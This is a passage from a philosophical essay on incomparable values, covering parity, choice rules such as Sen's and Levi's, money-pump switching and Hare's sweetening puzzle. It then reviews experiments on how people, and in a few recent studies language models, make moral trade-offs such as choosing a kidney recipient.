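Rabinowicz defines parity without relying on the chain. For him, one option is better than another if we are rationally required to prefer it, and two options are on a par if we may prefer either. This fits the agency's case, since an official who favours 0.4 and one who favours 0.7 could both be reasonable. According to the encyclopedia, the definition allows fifteen logically possible relations between options, including parity.

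Dorr and colleagues object to Rabinowicz's account of cases where reason requires us either to prefer *x* to *y* or to be indifferent, and allows both attitudes. On his account, *x* is then at least as good as *y*, and *y* is not at least as good as *x*, but *x* is not better than *y*. This conflicts with the ordinary meaning of these words. Rabinowicz accepts the consequence, and one can adopt his definition of parity as a useful technical notion without claiming that it captures ordinary usage.

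The accounts have different consequences for the argument that consequentialism and deontology both need a well-defined problem:

| How A and B are related | Is there a correct trade-off rate? | What becomes of the original argument |
|---|---|---|
| One is better or they are equal, but nobody knows which | Yes | Only the weak reading survives |
| It is vague which is better | No single rate is definitely correct | The strong reading is partly right, but the range still rules out some policies |
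| They are on a par | No rate ranks them | The agency cannot optimise, but it can compare the policies and choose rationally |
| They are incomparable | No | The ranking is really missing |

If Comparability is true, only the first two rows are possible. The evidence does not clearly favour either of them over parity, since people would hesitate between A and B in much the same way on any of these accounts.

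### Choosing an unbeaten option

Even a real gap in the ranking blocks choice only if choosing well requires a complete ranking. If A and B are incommensurable, the agency cannot optimise, but it may adopt either under Sen's standard, which requires only that no other option is better. When the ranking is complete, optimising and Sen's standard select the same options.

Sen's standard still rules out a lot. If the agency's current policy saves 90 lives with a 15-point gap, the agency may not keep that policy while it waits for a ranking of A and B, because both are better. An agency that insisted on optimising would have no justified choice, even though it knew that A and B were both improvements.

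Chang rejects Sen's standard, on which an option may be chosen if nothing is better, for options that are truly incomparable. Her view, comparativism, holds that a choice is justified by some positive fact about how the options compare. The fact that nothing is better describes only how they do not compare. Comparativism therefore rules out a justified choice between incomparable options but allows one between options that are on a par.

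Raz's view that undefeated reasons justify a choice fits the liver agency better, since the official who adopts A can cite the lives it saves and explain why she rejected the current policy. Chang's demand makes more sense when few options can be compared. If an agency had ten policies and could not compare any two, all ten would be unbeaten, so the standard would not narrow the choice.

Satisficers ask for less than Sen does. They think people may sometimes choose an option that is good enough even when they know another is better. That can be sensible when choosing a sandwich. But an agency that adopted A when it could have adopted A+ would save one fewer patient each year, and would have to justify this to the patient's family by saying that 100 lives were enough.

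### Levi's rule

Isaac Levi's book *Hard Choices* (1986), which shares its title with Chang's article, proposes a stricter standard for people who have not settled how to weigh their values. An agent may choose any option that is best on at least one weighting that is still permissible. If *w* can be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.8, the agency choosing between A and B may adopt either, since A is best at 0.4 and B is best at 0.7. The same is true of A+ and B. If all three are available, the agency must not adopt A, because A+ is better at every value of *w*.

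So far this agrees with Sen, but the two differ once we add a compromise, policy E, which saves 97 lives and leaves a 7-point gap. The table gives each policy's score, which is the number of lives it saves minus *w* times the gap it leaves.

| Value of *w* | Policy A | Policy B | Policy E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 96.4 | 94.8 | 94.9 |
| 0.5 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 93.5 |
| 0.8 | 90.4 | 92.8 | 91.4 |

E is better than B at the lowest rate and better than A at the highest, so neither policy beats it across the whole range, and Sen's standard permits it. But E beats B only when *w* is below one third and beats A only when *w* is above 0.6, so it is never the best of the three. Levi's rule therefore excludes it.

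Levi's rule is better for an agency that wants the best policy, because whatever the right rate is, some other policy is better than E. Averaging over the possible rates doesn't make E the best either, since a policy's average score is its score at the average rate. An agency might still adopt E to avoid a serious mistake, because E is never more than 1.5 lives behind the best policy, while B can be 1.6 behind and A 2.4. Officials who want a compromise that nobody finds very bad therefore have some reason to prefer Sen's longer shortlist.

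The choice of range affects the verdict, as it did for Suikkanen's admissible rates. If the officials raised the lower limit from 0.3 to 0.55, they could no longer choose A over B.

### Losing by permitted steps

Rules that permit several options can lead an agent, one permitted choice at a time, to a worse option than the one it started with. Suppose the agency is using A+ and changes to B, which is permissible. A year later A+ is no longer available, and the agency changes from B to A, which is also permissible. It now saves one life a year fewer than it did with A+, with no improvement in access. If somebody then offered to restore A+ for a small fee, the agency ought to pay, and the cycle could begin again.

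An official who simply doesn't know the true rate can avoid this. If the possible rates average 0.55 on her evidence, she can rank A+ above B and B above A, and keep to that ranking. The difficulty is greater for anyone who thinks no single rate is correct and either policy is permissible each time.

Nien-hê Hsieh replies that the reasons for choosing an option often count against constant switching. According to the encyclopedia, he points out that a career goes well only if a person stays with it, so someone who keeps switching between law and music is in effect choosing neither. The same is often true of public policies. Hospitals need time to learn a new system, and an agency that switched between two policies every year might never achieve the results of either. But this shows that switching has drawbacks without explaining what is wrong with it when it is easy, and two changes are enough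 to cause the loss.

Broome's answer applies to easy switches too. He argues that someone who chooses law over a career in music has also chosen law over any less successful music career. By the same reasoning, when the agency chose B over A+, it also chose B over A. The agency may change its mind, and Broome sees nothing irrational in its ending up worse off if it rejects the earlier decision. Endorsing both decisions at once would be puzzling, because moving from A+ to B makes sense only if *w* is at least 0.625, and moving from B to A only if *w* is at most 0.5.

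Chang would have the agency commit itself to B and so create a will-based reason to keep it. But people can undo such commitments at any moment, so Broome's requirement of consistency does more to prevent the loss.

His answer does make the agency's options depend on its past. An agency that had always used B could adopt A without disowning anything, while one that had given up A+ for B could not. This is reasonable for a public body, because choosing B over A+ tells patients something about how much it values access, and they can object if it later acts on a lower value without admitting the change. If the agency knows from the start that both changes will be on offer, it can more simply compare whole plans and rule out any that ends with A, since that is worse than keeping A+.

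### Taking the sugar

Risk creates a different problem for anyone who believes in gaps. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, considers preferences that are insensitive to "mild sweetening", which means that a small improvement to either option doesn't settle the choice between them. Let B+ be a version of policy B that saves 97 lives with the same 4-point gap. The agency must choose between two gambles on a fair coin:

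| Coin | Gamble X | Gamble Y |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | A+ (101 lives, 12 points) | B (96 lives, 4 points) |
| Tails | B+ (97 lives, 4 points) | A (100 lives, 12 points) |

For any rate *w*, the average score of X is 99 − 8*w* and that of Y is 98 − 8*w*. Every weighting therefore favours X by one life, and Levi's rule permits only X. But if the coin lands heads, the comparison is between A+ and B, and if it lands tails, it is between B+ and A. Neither pair contains an outcome that is better than the other at every permissible rate. If these are real gaps, the agency knows before the toss that X will not turn out better than Y.

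Hare concludes that we should take X, the gamble with the sugar in it. One argument for this uses a third gamble, Z, which gives A on heads and B on tails. Z offers the same chances as Y, an even chance of each policy, and X is better than Z by one life whichever way the coin lands. If only the chances matter, and not which side of the coin brings which policy, X must be better than Y too. Opponents deny that only the chances matter. They point out that someone who saw the coin could not tell the agency that X had the better result, and they doubt that the agency has a reason to prefer X just because it hasn't looked.

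The encyclopedia reports little consensus on this. *Hard Choices Made Harder* starts from Hare's puzzle and shows that no decision theory for preferences with gaps can satisfy all of a handful of individually plausible constraints, so anyone who accepts such preferences has to give up at least one.

The puzzle is much less serious if the ranking is only vague or unknown. At a rate of 0.55, A+ is better than B by 0.6 lives and B+ is better than A by 1.4, so X gives the better result however the coin lands. The same holds at every rate between 0.375 and 0.625. The agency therefore cannot say that X will definitely not turn out better, which was the main premise of the argument against taking X. Someone who believes the gaps are real and still wants the extra life must hold that one gamble can be better than another even though it does not give a better result on either side of the coin. If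 it seems obvious that the agency should take X, that is some evidence for treating the gap between A and B as vagueness or ignorance.

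## How people trade values off in experiments

Arguments about gaps in the ranking often start from a few philosophers' judgments about a pair of options. Psychologists have given similar choices to many more people, so we can check whether people act as if they had a trade-off rate, a strict order of priority or neither.

### Civilians and soldiers

Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, asked 1,745 American adults recruited online in 2016 how a country that is certain to win a war should end it. If it bombs no cities, millions of soldiers will die. The more civilians it kills by bombing, the sooner the enemy will surrender and the more soldiers will survive. Respondents said what they felt was morally right in 21 scenarios, in which each civilian death saved between 1.17 and 7 soldiers. Fifteen of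 the scenarios offered compromises that spared some civilians and saved some soldiers.

The researchers then looked for contradictions within each person's answers. The table shows two of their scenarios and a pair of invented answers that contradict each other.

| Scenario | Options (millions of civilians spared, millions of soldiers saved) | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| First | (3, 0), (2, 2), (1, 4), (0, 6) | (0, 6) |
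| Second | (2, 0), (1, 3), (0, 7) | (1, 3) |

In the first scenario, this person refuses to give up two million soldiers to spare a million civilians. In the second, the same person gives up four million soldiers to spare a million civilians. No consistent ranking on which it is better to save more people fits both answers:

1. Choosing (0, 6) when (1, 4) was available ranks (0, 6) at least as high as (1, 4), and so above (1, 3), which is worse than (1, 4).
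2. Choosing (1, 3) when (0, 7) was available ranks (1, 3) at least as high as (0, 7), and so above (0, 6), which is worse than (0, 7).

In economics, the generalised axiom of revealed preference rules out such contradictions, including those that run through longer chains of choices. When neither the civilians nor the soldiers had wanted the war, 71% of respondents never violated the axiom, and 94% had seven violations or fewer. Simulated respondents who chose at random had a median of 61 violations.

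Some people passed the test easily, because anyone who gives the same extreme answer every time cannot violate the axiom. The better evidence comes from the 71% of the sample who compromised at least once. In the same version of the dilemma, 59% of those who compromised never violated the axiom.

Most respondents therefore chose much as if they had a complete ranking, but few seem to have used a constant trade-off rate. Someone who always counted one civilian as worth two soldiers would almost never compromise. They would spare every civilian when saving each one meant fewer than two soldiers' deaths, and none when it meant more. In the formula Guzmán and colleagues fitted to the average answers, the rate depends on how many soldiers and civilians survive. By this formula, one civilian counts for about 1.25 soldiers when equal numbers survive, and for about 2.5 when four times as many soldiers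 as civilians survive.

The rate also changed with how responsible the soldiers and civilians were for the war. Each participant went through the scenarios twice, once with the willingness of either the soldiers or the civilians changed. Under the formula, at equal numbers, a civilian was worth about 2.1 soldiers when the soldiers had volunteered and about one when the civilians had supported the war. This looks more like a response to reasons than random fluctuation.

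Extreme answers are harder to interpret. The 367 people who gave the same answer throughout may not have been following a strict order of priority. Someone who always spared the civilians might have sacrificed them if each civilian death had saved a hundred soldiers instead of at most seven. Someone who always sacrificed them may simply have counted every life equally, because that option always led to the fewest deaths.

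The study partly tested Joshua Greene's theory that, in moral dilemmas, an emotional alarm against harming people conflicts with deliberate reasoning about costs and benefits. On one version of the theory, people cannot weigh the two against each other, so nobody would feel that a compromise is right. Greene replied that his model allows for compromise judgements. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answer that the model still cannot explain why people's compromises are so consistent.

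This experiment is weaker evidence about deep value conflicts, because the dilemma has lives on both sides. People who can weigh civilians against soldiers may still be unable to weigh lives against equal access to transplants. Respondents also could not decline to answer. Someone who thought several outcomes were incommensurable could have settled on a rough rate for trading them off early in the roughly 15-minute session and kept to it. Their answers would look the same as those of someone who had a complete ranking all along.

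### Trade-offs that cause outrage

Raz argued that a real friend would be indignant at an offer of money to end the friendship. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues studied this kind of reaction in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000). They call a trade-off "taboo" if it sets a sacred value, such as a life, against a secular one, such as money, and "tragic" if it sets two sacred values against each other.

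In one experiment, 228 participants read about Robert, a hospital director, and Johnny, a five-year-old boy who needed a liver transplant. In the taboo version, Robert could spend $1,000,000 on saving Johnny or on other things, such as equipment and doctors' salaries. In the tragic version, he had one liver available for transplant and had to choose between Johnny and another boy who was equally ill. Some participants read that Robert decided quickly, and others that he thought about it for a long time. The table shows the participants' average outrage on a scale from 1 to 7.

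| Robert's choice | He decided quickly | He deliberated at length |
|---|---|---|
| Johnny or money (taboo) | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| Johnny or another boy (tragic) | 4.37 | 3.18 |

Participants were angriest when Robert thought for a long time and then spent the money on the hospital's other needs. Even when he saved Johnny, they thought worse of him for hesitating. When he had to choose between two boys, however, they thought better of him for taking his time.

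What counts as taboo depends partly on politics. In an earlier experiment, Tetlock and colleagues recruited 127 students from campus political groups. Buying and selling things such as votes, body parts and adoption rights outraged conservatives, liberals and socialists. It hardly bothered the libertarians, but the sample included only twelve of them.

These experiments measured what people thought of someone else's decision, and the same participants might have spent the money differently if they had been running the hospital. The researchers note that people's choices may not match what they say about sacred values. Even if people are outraged by the trade-off, the hospital still faces it, because a million dollars spent on Johnny cannot also buy equipment that might save other patients. Describing the choice in those terms may also change people's reaction. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock,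 2003) reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone presents it as a routine or tragic one.

### Values people say they will never trade

In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) studied values that people refuse to trade off against others, especially economic ones. Taken literally, such a refusal gives the value lexical priority. They propose that protected values come from deontological rules about actions. If so, people should care about their own part in a transaction as well as its results. In five studies, people who refused to trade a value also tended to say that the amount of harm made no difference, feel angry at the idea of a trade-off, and deny that one was necessary. These correlations fit the proposal but don't show that rules cause the refusals.

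In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) tested whether people would stick to their claims that some values must never be traded off. Each of the seven experiments had between 46 and 63 participants, mostly students. In the first, participants judged 13 acts, such as felling every tree in an old-growth forest, and on average called 57% of them unacceptable no matter how great the benefits.

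In another experiment, researchers asked people to imagine a benefit that would justify each act. The share of acts that people ruled out whatever the benefit then fell from 48% to 34%, while it hardly changed for acts they had not reconsidered. Some absolute statements were therefore hasty generalisations, but people kept to most of them after reconsidering.

People also made exceptions to their absolute values when the risk was small. In an experiment about genetically engineered wheat, the possible harms included deaths from allergic reactions and the extinction of wild plants. Even when people had said they would not accept a harm, they approved the wheat 43% of the time if the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was 1 in 10 million. When the chance was 1 in 10, they approved it less than 8% of the time.

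Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held". The wheat experiment supports this less well than the imagined benefits do, because someone can refuse every trade-off above a certain level of risk and ignore smaller risks, as Barrington's rounding rule allows. Baron and Leshner mention that people may treat very low probabilities as zero.

It also asked people to imagine being the US president and having to cut one of two government programmes. When they had protected both programmes, in two thirds of cases they did not think it immoral to cut either. But in 23% of cases they said such choices could always be avoided, compared with 12% for programmes they had not protected. People can more easily believe that two values are both absolute if they never expect the two to conflict.

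The form of the question can even reverse the result. In *Protected values and omission bias*, Ritov and Baron (1999) found that people with protected values are especially reluctant to cause harm by acting, as opposed to letting it happen. One of their questions concerns a dam that threatens 20 species of fish. Opening it would save them but wipe out some species downstream, and respondents give the largest number of downstream extinctions at which they would still open it. People who hold fish species as a protected value tend to give a lower number than others do, as if not causing extinctions themselves mattered more to them than saving the 20 species.

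Bartels and Medin, in *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, gave this question and two similar ones to half of a group of 74 students and found the same pattern. They asked the other half whether they would open the dam if doing so killed 2 species, then 6, 10, 14 and 18. In this format, students with protected values accepted more extinctions than students without them. Bartels and Medin suggest that a series of questions leads people to focus on the net benefit, whereas asking for a single limit leads them to focus on whether to act at all. The sample is small, but the reversal is a good reason not to infer from one kind of question that people give a value strict priority.

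Protected values were more stable in Tanner and Medin's *Protected values: No omission bias and no framing effects* (2004). There, the way a choice was described affected people with few protected values but not people with strong ones.

In *The price of your soul*, Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012) had 43 adults choose between pairs of statements such as "You believe in God" and "You do not believe in God". The participants could then name a price, from $1 to $100 in real money, for signing a document that stated the opposite of their choice, or they could refuse to sell. Most responses were either the $1 minimum or a refusal. When 28 of the participants repeated the choices 6 to 14 months later, they gave the same answer in 96.4% of the cases where they had refused to sell.

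Those convictions were clearly stable, but the experiment cannot show that people would have refused to sell them for any amount of money. As Berns and colleagues acknowledge, some people may have refused only because they thought $100 was too little. Those who did sell only signed a piece of paper, and may have kept the belief.

### Who gets the kidney

Few of these experiments let people decline to choose. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) examined that option with invented patients who need the same kidney, and compared human answers from earlier studies with those of nine language models. The 289 people who compared eight types of patient usually put age before drinking habits, but some favoured an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had had cancer. Two DeepSeek models always favoured the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama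 3.3 70B always favoured the lighter drinker.

The paper compares these models' choices to a lexical order. But every patient was either 30 or 70 years old, and drank either once a month or five times a day, so a model that gave age a large but finite weight would also favour the younger patient every time. Distinguishing the two would require patients whose ages differed by only a year or two.

In another experiment, respondents could flip a coin instead of choosing a patient. People did so at a fairly even rate across the scenarios, and far more often than any of the models. The models hardly ever did, although Claude 3.5 Haiku did so more than the rest. Giving the models other ways to avoid choosing, such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information", made little difference overall.

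Human coin flips were spread evenly across the scenarios, which suggests that conflicting values were not the only cause. In 9 of the 14 scenarios in the original experiment, the patients differed in only one respect, such as how much they drank. Someone who flips a coin in that case may believe that drinking should not affect who gets a kidney and that an equal chance is fairest, rather than being unable to weigh one value against another.

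Dickerson and colleagues also trained four smaller models on choices made by 132 people. The models became better at predicting human choices and began to flip coins, as people sometimes did when undecided, but often in the wrong cases. More than 60% of the models' coin flips were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and the models missed more than three quarters of the cases where the person had flipped a coin.

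*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) finds that newer and larger models, such as GPT-5.1, choose more decisively between following and breaking a moral rule than earlier ones did. But in *Act or Escalate?* (2026), six models that could escalate a decision instead of making it did so in 68–100% of dilemmas from the Moral Machine collection. They included Llama 4 Maverick, two versions of Qwen3.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, which had hardly ever flipped a coin over the kidneys. The kidney study used different dilemmas as well as different options, so the comparison is rough, but how often a model declines to choose probably depends on what declining involves. Stronger models released since then may behave differently.

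### What choices cannot settle

Consistent choices do not show that the weights behind them are correct. Two officials setting liver-allocation policy could each be consistent yet adopt different policies because they use different trade-off rates. An official who gave no weight to patients from one region could be just as consistent. A consistency test can reveal that someone's choices fit no ranking, but it cannot show which ranking is correct.

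Refusing to choose does not show that there is no answer. A person may refuse because they lack information, dislike the responsibility or object to the question. An experimenter could test for a tie by slightly improving one patient's prospects and asking again, as in the small improvement argument. But people who still flipped the coin might simply not know whose claim was stronger.
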